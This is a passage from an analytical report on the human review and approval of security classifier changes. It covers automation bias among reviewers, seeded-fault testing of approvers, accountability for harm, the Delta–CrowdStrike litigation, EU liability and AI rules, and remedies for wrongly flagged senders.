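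Managers and a change advisory board usually have to approve major changes, which are those a firm considers high-risk or high-impact. The boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about the boards' effectiveness and suggested that many did more "flight control" than checking. The law firm Osborne Clarke described the same figures as showing a tendency towards "rubber-stamping".

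### What approval and incident rates can show

A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are faulty. A perfect board would approve 950, or 95%. A board that rejected 50 at random would also approve 95%, but would stop only two or three of the faulty ones on average.

Even together, a board's approval rate and incident rate give little indication of how well it catches faulty changes. Suppose a board approves 90% of 1,000 major changes, and 3.8% of the approved ones, or about 34, cause an incident. If all 100 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board stopped 100 of 134 faulty changes, or about 75%, but if all 100 were sound, it stopped none.

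Comparing types of change is no better a test of whether review works. Major changes failed more often despite closer scrutiny, but they were probably riskier to begin with, and participants in the FCA's workshops attributed the failures to complexity. Emergency changes, which get quicker approval, failed slightly less often than average, but the FCA notes that staff may not have recorded a new incident when the one they were trying to fix was still open.

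The boards that rejected nothing are harder to defend. The average firm in the sample made almost 3,000 major changes in the year, and about 113 of them caused incidents. If a board at such a firm reviewed and approved all these changes, it let all 113 through. It may still have helped, because people who expect questions about their proposals may prepare better or withdraw weak ones, and the board may have asked for improvements before approving. Some faults may also have been impossible to see in the proposals. The figures justify testing such a board before deciding whether to abolish it.

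### Formal approval and failed changes

A more direct approach is to compare organisations that require formal approval with those that don't. DORA, a research team at Google Cloud, did this in *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a survey of almost 1,000 people. It found no evidence that approval by an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, was associated with a lower rate of failed changes. Respondents whose organisations required such approval were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". DORA attributes this to approval slowing releases down, which leads teams to release changes in larger, riskier batches.

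The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence against approval than it appears. DORA grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they recovered from failures, and how many changes failed. The first two measure speed. Approval takes time, so organisations that require it will tend to score worse on those two measures even if approval prevents failures.

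The finding about failed changes has a different weakness. Respondents chose their failure rate from bands, and the lowest band was 0–15%. All three of the FCA's average rates fall in that band. A board that cut failures from 4% to 2% would be very valuable, but the survey couldn't have detected the reduction.

The survey also collected data at one point in time and looked for correlations, so it can't establish what caused what. Frequent failures may lead organisations to introduce approval boards, and DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts, and says the sample was probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, an approach that joins software development with operations and favours frequent, automated releases. Only 1% of respondents worked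 in information security. One sentence in the report, read literally, means that earlier research had linked heavyweight approval to lower failure rates, but this contradicts the surrounding argument and is probably a mistake.

DORA recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early and automatic limits on what even an approved change can do. Its current guidance, which still relies on the 2019 survey, also advises teams to flag high-risk changes for extra scrutiny. The board would coordinate teams and make business decisions, such as whether to accept more risk for an earlier release. This resembles the arrangement proposed earlier for the mail filter.

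Later evidence gives this advice some support. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report* found that firms with less manual approval and more automation were more likely to have highly effective change management, but both companies sell automation software. In the FCA's sample, firms that released smaller changes more often had fewer failures. Firms that did more of their development by DevOps methods had a slightly higher failure rate, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. The FCA also considered peer review prone to human error.

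These studies all cover software changes in general, not security classifiers. Their advice transfers fairly well to detection rules, because a colleague can read a rule and see what it does, but a retrained model has no such text to read. Incident counts are also less useful for classifiers. A bank soon learns that its payment system has stopped, but a mail filter's 25 new misses a day might never appear in an incident log.

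### Over-reliance on automated advice

A reviewer who sees that a candidate has passed automated tests may stop looking for faults. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. In an error of commission, people follow wrong advice, for example by approving a broad exception because a program recommended it. In an error of omission, they overlook something the program did not flag, such as harm to small suppliers from a candidate whose overall results are good.

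*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as

(wrong recommendations that a person follows) / (all wrong recommendations)

If a program wrongly passes 20 faulty candidates and a reviewer then approves 8 of them, the reviewer's error rate is 40%. The reviewer might have made some of these mistakes without the program, so a fair test also needs reviewers who judge the same candidates without seeing its result.

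Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes. Twenty restricted decisions that machines make alone, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make the outcome worse when they override it. Police in London, for example, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Some evidence pointed the other way, including an evaluation in which staff overrode many of a child-welfare tool's errors. But Green concluded that oversight policies create a false sense of security and help faulty algorithms gain acceptance.

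Green was writing about people who check individual decisions, a job closer to reviewing alerts than to reviewing changes. He proposed that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, show that any planned human oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. Approving a classifier before release is more like the review Green recommends than the oversight he criticises, but his demand for evidence that oversight works applies to it too.

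The research may also exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who had little reason to be careful with tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work.

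#### An experiment with planted errors

Over-reliance did appear, however, in an experiment with security professionals doing a realistic task for performance-related pay. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent with 167 security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The analysts were randomly assigned to three groups: 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short justifications, 52 worked without the agent, and 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with those it classified as malicious first, but did not see its verdicts.

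The agent had classified every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue, a malicious email with a "harmless" verdict and a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The analysts who saw the verdicts had been told that about 95% of "harmless" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | With verdicts | Without the agent |
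|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | Missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Wrongly flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, correctly called malicious | Agreed | 88% | 82% |

A false "harmless" verdict nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. Correct "harmless" verdicts cut the share of harmless emails that analysts wrongly flagged from 35% to 14%. The six-point differences for "malicious" verdicts could easily be due to chance.

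The verdicts may not explain the whole increase in misses, because the order of the emails also differed. Analysts without the agent received their emails in random order, while those with verdicts reached the planted miss among 19 harmless emails at the end of the queue, when they may have been less alert. Results from the group that had this second order but saw no verdicts could separate the two effects, but Bono's table omits them.

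Bono, who works for Microsoft, concluded that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and that organisations should let the agent close emails it considers harmless because analysts would mostly agree with it. But when the agent wrongly labelled attacks harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts still caught 54% of them, while analysts without the agent caught 83%. A security operations centre could instead have people review a random sample of the emails the agent considers harmless, without showing them its verdicts.

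Average performance can conceal such errors. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark of another vendor's product, found that analysts with AI assistance were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. A tool can produce gains like these and still mislead analysts in the few cases it gets wrong.

These experiments concern single emails and alerts, so applying them to people who approve new models is an inference. It seems reasonable because "all tests passed", like a "harmless" verdict, implies that there is nothing for the reviewer to find. Even for alerts, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little research on how different signals of trustworthiness affect analysts' decisions.

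#### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Having the program explain its recommendation can either reduce or increase over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the program's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to 20 messages that a candidate wrongly blocks would probably help an approver more than a paragraph about why the candidate is safe.

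*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports an experiment in which 12 security analysts and 12 students each judged 16 simulated alerts, using four styles of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time with only a display of the program's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display and an optional rationale. They worked fastest with the written rationale alone, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Each person saw only four alerts in each style and nobody worked without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much any of the styles helped. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, and calls her recommendations preliminary.

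Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An approver could read the proposal and the example messages, write down a provisional decision, and only then see whether the automatic checks passed. This takes longer, so it makes more sense for a new threshold than for a weekly retrain.

Rejecting a change should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. A form that requires a written reason to reject a change but only a click to approve it therefore favours approval, so it should require a reason for both.

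Giving reviewers more time may help less than expected. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that people relied more on automation under time pressure in some studies and less in others.

### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers' own opinions are a poor guide to how well they review. Most board members who answered the FCA's questionnaire were confident in their ability to assess risks and approve major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspected they were overrating themselves. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) found a similar mismatch. Software professionals said they checked AI suggestions critically and saw no harm to security, but earlier experiments had found such harm.

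A better test is to give reviewers proposals with known faults. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used a similar method in a laboratory. The researchers planted plausible false information in a language model's answers, recorded what participants did, and measured how much of the false information affected their final work. For the mail filter, seeded proposals might include:

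- a candidate model that the team tested on messages older than some of its training data
- a candidate with a good average false-positive rate that blocks seven times as much mail from small suppliers
- an exception described as covering one supplier that covers everyone who uses the same mailing service
- a routine-looking retrain that adds a new source of data about staff

Someone outside the review team should prepare these test proposals, and the release program must block them from being installed even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not when. If the results are recorded by name, the tests are also staff monitoring, so the staff representative should see the plan before testing starts.

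#### What the results mean

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 seeded faults, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The uncertainty is large. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of seeded faults and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. With 70 catches out of 100, it would run from about 60% to 78%.

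A catch rate is informative only alongside the rate of false rejections, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose 2% of retrains are faulty, and reviewers reject 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. In the earlier example of a weekly retrain, a day's delay for review let through ten more malicious messages, and a faulty retrain blocked 1,500 extra legitimate ones. If the two kinds of error count equally, review prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,500 = 21 errors per retrain. The delay adds ten errors, and false rejections add about seven more if a wrongly rejected retrain has to wait another week.

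Review therefore comes out ahead by 21 to 17. But if the true catch rate is 48%, it prevents only about 14 errors and does more harm than good. Twenty seeded faults are too few to show whether this review is worthwhile. With 100 seeded faults and the same measured catch rate, review would come out slightly ahead even at the lower end of the interval.

A catch rate measured with seeded faults applies only to similar faults. Reviewers might catch nine out of ten technical mistakes but only five out of ten cases of harm to a particular group, and an overall rate of 70% would not show the difference. Faults from the organisation's own past incidents are more realistic than invented ones, but experienced reviewers may recognise them.

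Seeding too often also distorts the results. If a team adds 20 faulty proposals to 100 real ones, at least a sixth of what reviewers see is bad, and they will probably look harder than usual. Adding one faulty proposal for every ten real ones is less intrusive, but at 100 real proposals a year, it would take two years to reach 20. Small teams could instead have reviewers judge a set of old proposals whose outcomes are known. This is faster, but people may be more careful in an exercise than during routine review.

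Tests of reviewers do not cover changes that the reviewers never see. Most firms in the FCA's review did not track their suppliers' changes, although changes caused 22% of the supplier incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2019. A mail filter's customer should therefore also count the changes it learned of only after something went wrong.

#### Time, reasons and overrides

A very short review time can show that nobody read the proposal. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the median approval comes after 40 seconds, most reviewers are relying on the summary or on the author. A longer time is weak evidence that someone did read it, because a reviewer can leave the file open while doing something else. Rajhans recommends recording which explanations an analyst opened before acting, and a system for approving changes could record whether the approver opened the example messages.

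The reasons a board rejects proposals are more informative than the number it rejects. A board that rejects 10% of proposals for missing forms and clashing dates may catch no faults, even though its approval rate looks healthier than that of a board that rejects 3% for harmful exceptions. The team should also record changes that authors made because of a reviewer's question, since a useful review often ends in approval of a better proposal.

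Finally, the team should follow up on cases in which reviewers overrode the automatic checks. If a reviewer approved a candidate that had failed, the team can judge that decision by how the candidate performs after release. The team can also run rejected candidates that had passed in shadow mode to see whether the reviewer was right.

Suppose reviewers reject 12 retrains in this way, and two weeks in shadow mode show that three were faulty and nine were sound. Three quarters of the rejections were wrong, but on the earlier figures, the rejections prevented 4,500 wrongly blocked messages and let through about 630 attacks. They were therefore worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than seven times as much harm as a wrongly blocked message. This method doesn't suit vetoes on legal grounds, such as a privacy officer's objection to the use of resignation notices.

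### Signs of approval without scrutiny

Several patterns suggest that reviewers approve changes as a matter of routine, but each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No rejections or requested improvements in a year, although approved changes did harm | The faults were not visible in the proposals | Seed visible faults; add the missing evidence to the file |
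| Approvals much faster than anyone could read the file | The changes are trivial | Move them into a pre-approved range, or shorten the file |
| Many approvals at once, just before a release | Reviewers set aside one time for the work | Compare catch rates for single and batched proposals; limit the batch |
| Rejections only for missing forms or clashing dates | Authors have already removed the technical faults | Have a program check forms and dates; ask reviewers about likely harm |
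| Reviewers always agree with the automatic checks | The checks are right | Seed faults that the checks pass; hide their result until the reviewer has decided |

High agreement is particularly hard to interpret. The university analysts whom Banstola and colleagues studied may have reused so much of their AI assistant's text simply because it was good. Distinguishing justified agreement from over-reliance requires testing reviewers on cases with known errors.

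If reviewers do badly in a test, adding another approver helps only if that person catches faults the others miss. Two people who each catch 70% of faults would catch 91% between them if their misses were independent, but fewer if both rely on the same summary of test results, because they will tend to miss the same faults. A team can check this by giving the second reviewer the six seeded faults that the first missed. If the second reviewer also misses all six, a third approver is unlikely to help, and it would be better to give one of the reviewers different evidence, such as the blocked messages themselves.

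## Who answers for an approved change that does harm

Suppose the organisation let a SOC analyst approve the candidate model with the lower threshold. The filter now blocks 350 messages a day from small suppliers instead of 50. One was a bid, and the supplier that sent it lost the contract. The analyst approved the change, but an engineer built the model, the chief operating officer decided how many blocked messages one missed attack was worth, and a vendor may have supplied the software.

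### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may face consequences, which can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum need not impose any, but if none are possible, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition fits a company well enough.

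By this standard, a vendor that publishes notes on every new model is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular has to examine them. Consulting stakeholders doesn't make anyone accountable either. Bovens treats participation as a contribution to a decision and accountability as something that comes after it. A staff representative who comments on a proposal may have influenced it, but someone must still answer to staff if it goes wrong.

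Accountability also differs from responsibility for a task and from legal liability. The analyst is responsible for reading the proposal, accountable to the head of security for how well they read it, and probably not liable to the supplier. But a company can be liable without anyone explaining anything, for example if its insurer pays a claim and the matter ends there.

### Many hands and the nearest human

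Outsiders often can't tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways a forum can respond: it can hold to account the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member for everything the organisation did, or each person for their own contribution. Holding any member to account for everything is usually unfair, since it would treat a clerk like the director who gave the order. Judging individual contributions is the fairest method but requires detailed knowledge of who did what, which the supplier doesn't have.

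For the mail filter, the company should answer to the supplier for the harm, and individuals should answer to the company for their part in it. Otherwise the supplier would have to investigate the company's approval process before it could complain.

Inside the company, people may still blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and of the people who designed and managed it.

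One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but points out that the designers had not given them the reading they needed, and that managers had tolerated trouble with a clogged pipe for weeks.

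An approver who sees only the candidate classifier's average false-positive rate is in a similar position to the operators who saw only the full tank. Elish's cases establish that people in this position can be blamed, but not how often they are. Conversely, someone who saw the warning signs may avoid blame by pointing to a process that several people signed.

### When blaming the approver would be fair

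It would be fair to blame the analyst only if they had the authority to stop the release, enough time to examine the proposal, the training to understand the evidence, and information from which a competent reviewer could have recognised the danger. An analyst whose manager overrides every refusal, or marks people down for delaying releases, has very little authority in practice.

A decision record can establish whether these conditions held. It differs from the file that the approvers receive beforehand because it also preserves what they did with it:

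| Entry | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions | Model, threshold, rules and exceptions before and after the change | Whether the approved change is the one that did the harm |
| Evidence shown | An unalterable copy of the file, which had no results by size of sender | Whether the analyst could have seen the harm coming |
| Trade-off | The chief operating officer's ratio of 15 blocked messages to one missed attack | Who made the policy that the analyst applied |
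| Objections and replies | Accounts payable asked about small suppliers; the engineer replied that the average was acceptable | Who knew of the risk and dismissed it |
| Time available | Request at 16:20, release planned for 17:00, three other approvals waiting | Whether a proper review was possible |
| Decision and reason | Approved, in the analyst's own words | What the analyst relied on |
| Follow-up | The engineer was to check complaints after a week | Who should have noticed the harm after release |

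On this record, the engineer has the most to explain, because they received a specific warning and responded by citing an average. The analyst should explain why they accepted that response, and the head of security should explain why they allowed 40 minutes for four approvals.

The team should add the outcome later without altering the original entries, because a fault looks obvious in hindsight. To correct for this, the company could give the same file to several qualified reviewers who don't know what happened. If most of them also approve the change, fixing the file or the procedure is more urgent than correcting the analyst.

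A single mistake is in any case weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful reviewers miss 30% of such faults, careless ones miss 90%, and one reviewer in ten is careless. When a reviewer misses a fault, the chance that this person is careless is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

which is a reason to look at their other reviews, but a poor basis for dismissing them.

The other side in a lawsuit may obtain detailed records, so employees may start to write reasons that reveal as little as possible. A company can limit this by not punishing people for doubts they recorded honestly. An approver who writes "no results for small suppliers, but the fraud is urgent" leaves a much more useful record than one who writes "reviewed and approved".

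### Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike

If a vendor's change does the harm, the customer's contract may decide who pays. Delta Air Lines (2024) sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024 over the failure of the company's detection file that July, claiming more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses. Its claims included gross negligence, computer trespass, breach of contract, fraud and product liability.

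Delta alleges that CrowdStrike neither tested the file properly nor released it in stages, and that a trial on one computer would have revealed the fault. It also says it had not enabled automatic updates. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its software but not new detection content, so the court may have to decide whether Delta, by refusing automatic software updates, had also refused new detection content. Delta also argues that Microsoft's certification of CrowdStrike's driver could not cover later files that changed how the driver behaved.

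The last argument is sound as a principle of review, because an approval covers only what the approver could examine. But applying it literally would require a new certificate for every detection rule, so certifying a range of changes in advance would be more practical.

CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's "antiquated IT infrastructure", according to Insurance Journal (2024). It also denies gross negligence and says Delta repeatedly refused help from CrowdStrike and Microsoft, as WABE's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over summer tech outage* reports. These arguments are partly about causation, since CrowdStrike could be to blame for the crash but not for every flight Delta cancelled in the following days. CrowdStrike also filed its own suit in federal court, citing a clause in the companies' agreement, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CrowdStrike strikes back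 against Delta with a lawsuit of its own* (2024).

On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike. She let the airline pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass and a narrower fraud claim, as KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presents the same ruling as a defeat for Delta because the judge applied the economic loss rule, which generally stops a company from using claims such as negligence to recover losses that its contract governs. Delta's contract with CrowdStrike caps liability and excludes indirect damages.

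Gross negligence matters because courts in Georgia generally don't let a contract excuse it. But according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike says this claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", which courts rarely recognise between businesses of this kind. At this stage, the judge was deciding whether Delta's allegations would support a claim if true, not whether they were true.

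The parties were still exchanging evidence when CrowdStrike filed its annual report on 5 March 2026, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts. CrowdStrike listed lawsuits over the outage as a continuing expense in its report for the quarter to 30 April.

People without a contract with CrowdStrike have done worse in court so far. In June 2025, a federal court dismissed a suit by airline passengers. It ruled that a federal statute overrides state-law claims related to airline services, even when passengers sue the airline's supplier, according to CrowdStrike (2025). The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026. In January 2026, the same court dismissed a suit by shareholders because they had not shown a plausible motive for fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

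CrowdStrike's accounts show about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance, which is a little over a third of what Delta alone says it lost. A customer that relies on the threat of a lawsuit to make its vendor careful should first check the liability cap in its contract. Being able to delay updates may protect the customer better.

### The EU's new product liability rules

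Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which applies to products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, makes it easier for some people to claim for harm from faulty software. They must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product whether the user installs it or reaches it through the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

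A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. An antivirus vendor could therefore be liable for faulty retraining years after selling the original program.

Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of any ability to continue learning. According to the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, so arguing that the model learned the behaviour by itself would be a poor defence.

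The directive would not help Delta or the supplier with the lost bid, however, because only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. These include death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Purely financial losses don't count by themselves. Someone whose antivirus program permanently deletes the only copy of their family photographs might have a claim, but if the program moves the photographs to a quarantine folder, they can restore them at no cost. A single missed virus probably wouldn't prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a filter to catch everything.

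A vendor can't exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order it to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and will presume the product was defective if it refuses. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, and a substantial modification starts a new period. A vendor that deletes its decision records after a year may therefore be unable to show what it tested.

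### When EU law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

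Most mail filter verdicts have no such effect. An automatic decision might if it freezes someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud or locks out a freelancer who then can't work. The regulation's recitals mention fraud prevention and service security among the purposes for which a law may authorise automated decisions, but a company still needs an actual law to rely on.

The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that people would repay loans, and a bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's fraud score could fall under Article 22 if a customer's staff nearly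 always follow it.

Approving a model before release does not satisfy Article 22, because the right concerns decisions about individuals. An approver who examines recall and false-positive rates has not considered the particular person whose account the system later freezes. A company may need people to review individual decisions as well as releases.

The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties of human oversight, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and most security classifiers are not. The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of minimal risk. AI systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure are high-risk, but the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. An email filter therefore does not become high-risk just because an electricity company uses it.

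Worker monitoring is the main exception. The Act covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about promotion and dismissal. A tool that a vendor sells only to detect stolen passwords probably falls outside this category. If an employer uses its scores in performance reviews, the tool's purpose has changed, and the employer may take on a provider's legal duties.

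The Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. Their employer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These requirements closely match the conditions for blaming an approver fairly. The Act also lets the provider of a system that continues to learn describe future changes in its first assessment, so that those changes don't require a new one. The FDA allows something similar for medical devices.

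These duties were due to apply to worker-monitoring systems from August 2026. An EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### When the flagged party fights back

#### Enigma and Malwarebytes

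In October 2016, the security company Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs" to include programs that users seemed to dislike. Its product then began flagging SpyHunter and RegHunter, two programs made by its competitor Enigma Software. Enigma sued, claiming that Malwarebytes had changed the criteria to harm a rival. Malwarebytes argued that it was exercising the judgement its users paid for and that US law protected it.

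Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies that provide tools for blocking material they or their users consider objectionable. In a case against Malwarebytes, a federal appeals court ruled in 2019 that this protection does not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. In 2023, it ruled that calling a program "malicious" or a "threat" can be a factual claim, which a competitor may challenge as false advertising, but that "potentially unwanted program" is an opinion. The judges were divided both times, and neither ruling established that Malwarebytes had acted in bad faith.

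Both sides have reason to worry, because a security company could use its classifier to remove rivals from customers' computers, and makers of dubious software could call themselves competitors and sue whenever a vendor warns people about them. A record of why Malwarebytes changed its criteria, with examples of the programs it had in mind, would be the obvious evidence of its motive. The wording of a label also deserves review, since "malicious" is a stronger claim than "unwanted" even if the classifier blocks the program either way.

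#### Political email in the US

The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail sent its fundraising messages to spam folders at the end of each month, when those messages raised the most money. Republicans could point to *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020* (2022), in which Iqbal, Khan and colleagues signed new email accounts up for candidates' mailing lists. Gmail marked about 68% of Republican candidates' mail as spam, compared with 8% of Democratic candidates' mail. Outlook marked more of the Democratic mail as spam, 96% compared with 75% of the Republican mail.

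Google says that it applies the same rules to everyone and that its filters respond to signals such as how often recipients mark a sender's mail as spam. A federal court dismissed the suit in 2023, finding that the committee had not adequately alleged bad faith, and dismissed an amended version in 2024. In August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer law, warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might be illegal.

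The experiment is good evidence of a difference but not of its cause. Campaigns that buy address lists or write every day will attract more complaints, and a filter trained on complaints will send more of their mail to spam, whatever their politics. A better test would compare Republican and Democratic campaigns with similar complaint rates and sending habits. Only Google has the data for this, so a sender who suspects bias can't prove it or rule it out.

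Google also tried letting campaigns bypass Gmail's usual spam detection. The Federal Election Commission allowed it to run a pilot for registered campaigns in 2022, although most members of the public who commented opposed it. The Republican committee didn't take part, and the pilot ended in early 2023. The senders and recipients of the same messages wanted opposite things, so consulting only one group would have been misleading.

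#### Google's false malware labels

In August 2026, Google's automated systems wrongly labelled sites on its blogging service, Blogger, as malicious and locked their owners out. TechRadar's *Google Blogger locks out thousands of users after malware false positive* refers to thousands of users in its headline but hundreds of sites in its text, and says the full extent is unknown. Google acknowledged a bug that had mislabelled sites for less than a day. It did not say whether a new model, a rule or something else caused the bug.

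Owners could click a button to request a review, but Google said it might permanently delete the blogs of those who didn't appeal. Moving their content to a new blog would break the terms of service. An owner on a long holiday could lose years of writing because of an error Google had already admitted. When a company knows a batch of verdicts is wrong, it should reverse the whole batch and suspend any deletion deadline.

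In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove content and to disclose their use of automation. Larger platforms must also handle complaints free of charge, and may not decide them using automation alone. These rules don't help people when a filter sends their private email to a spam folder.

### Appeal, correction, explanation and compensation

A wrongly flagged person may want four different things:

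| Remedy | What the person gets | What it leaves undone | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | A fresh decision | The same error may affect others | Attackers can appeal too |
| Correction | The message, file or site back | Losses during the delay | A broad exception may let attacks in |
| Explanation | Grounds to contest the decision or avoid a repeat | The item stays blocked | Attackers learn what to change |
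| Compensation | Money | The classifier may stay the same | People may invent losses |

An appeal does little good if the same program decides it using the same data. But a human reviewer faces another version of the base-rate problem. The mail filter blocks 500 legitimate and 950 malicious messages a day. If legitimate senders appeal 2% of their blocked messages and attackers appeal 10% of theirs, the reviewer receives 10 honest appeals and 95 dishonest ones a day. Wrongly accepting 5% of the dishonest appeals would release about five malicious messages a day. If an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should release only that message, because an exception for the sender is a change that needs its own approval.

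Correcting a mistake helps more people if the team also looks for others with the same problem. For example, when a supplier proves that its invoice was genuine, a program can find similar messages in the quarantine and a person can check a sample of them.

Compensation gives the classifier's owner a reason to care about outsiders, but it also affects where the owner sets the threshold. If the company paid £5 for each of its 500 false positives a day, it would pay about £900,000 a year. It could reduce that bill by letting more attacks through, exposing employees and customers who receive no such payment. Compensating people only for proven losses after an avoidable fault would distort the decision less, though small senders might find their losses hard to prove.

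Explanations raise the hardest security problem because attackers can use precise reasons to rewrite a message. Even a yes or no helps someone who submits 20 versions of it. The filter's owner can limit the number of appeals per account, delay the answers and give reasons in broad categories.

Some reasons are safe to disclose in full. An honest sender who reads "Your mail server failed authentication" knows what to repair, and an attacker who fixes the same fault has to use a domain that others can identify and block. A message such as "The model gave your message a score of 0.91" helps an honest sender much less and lets an attacker measure progress.

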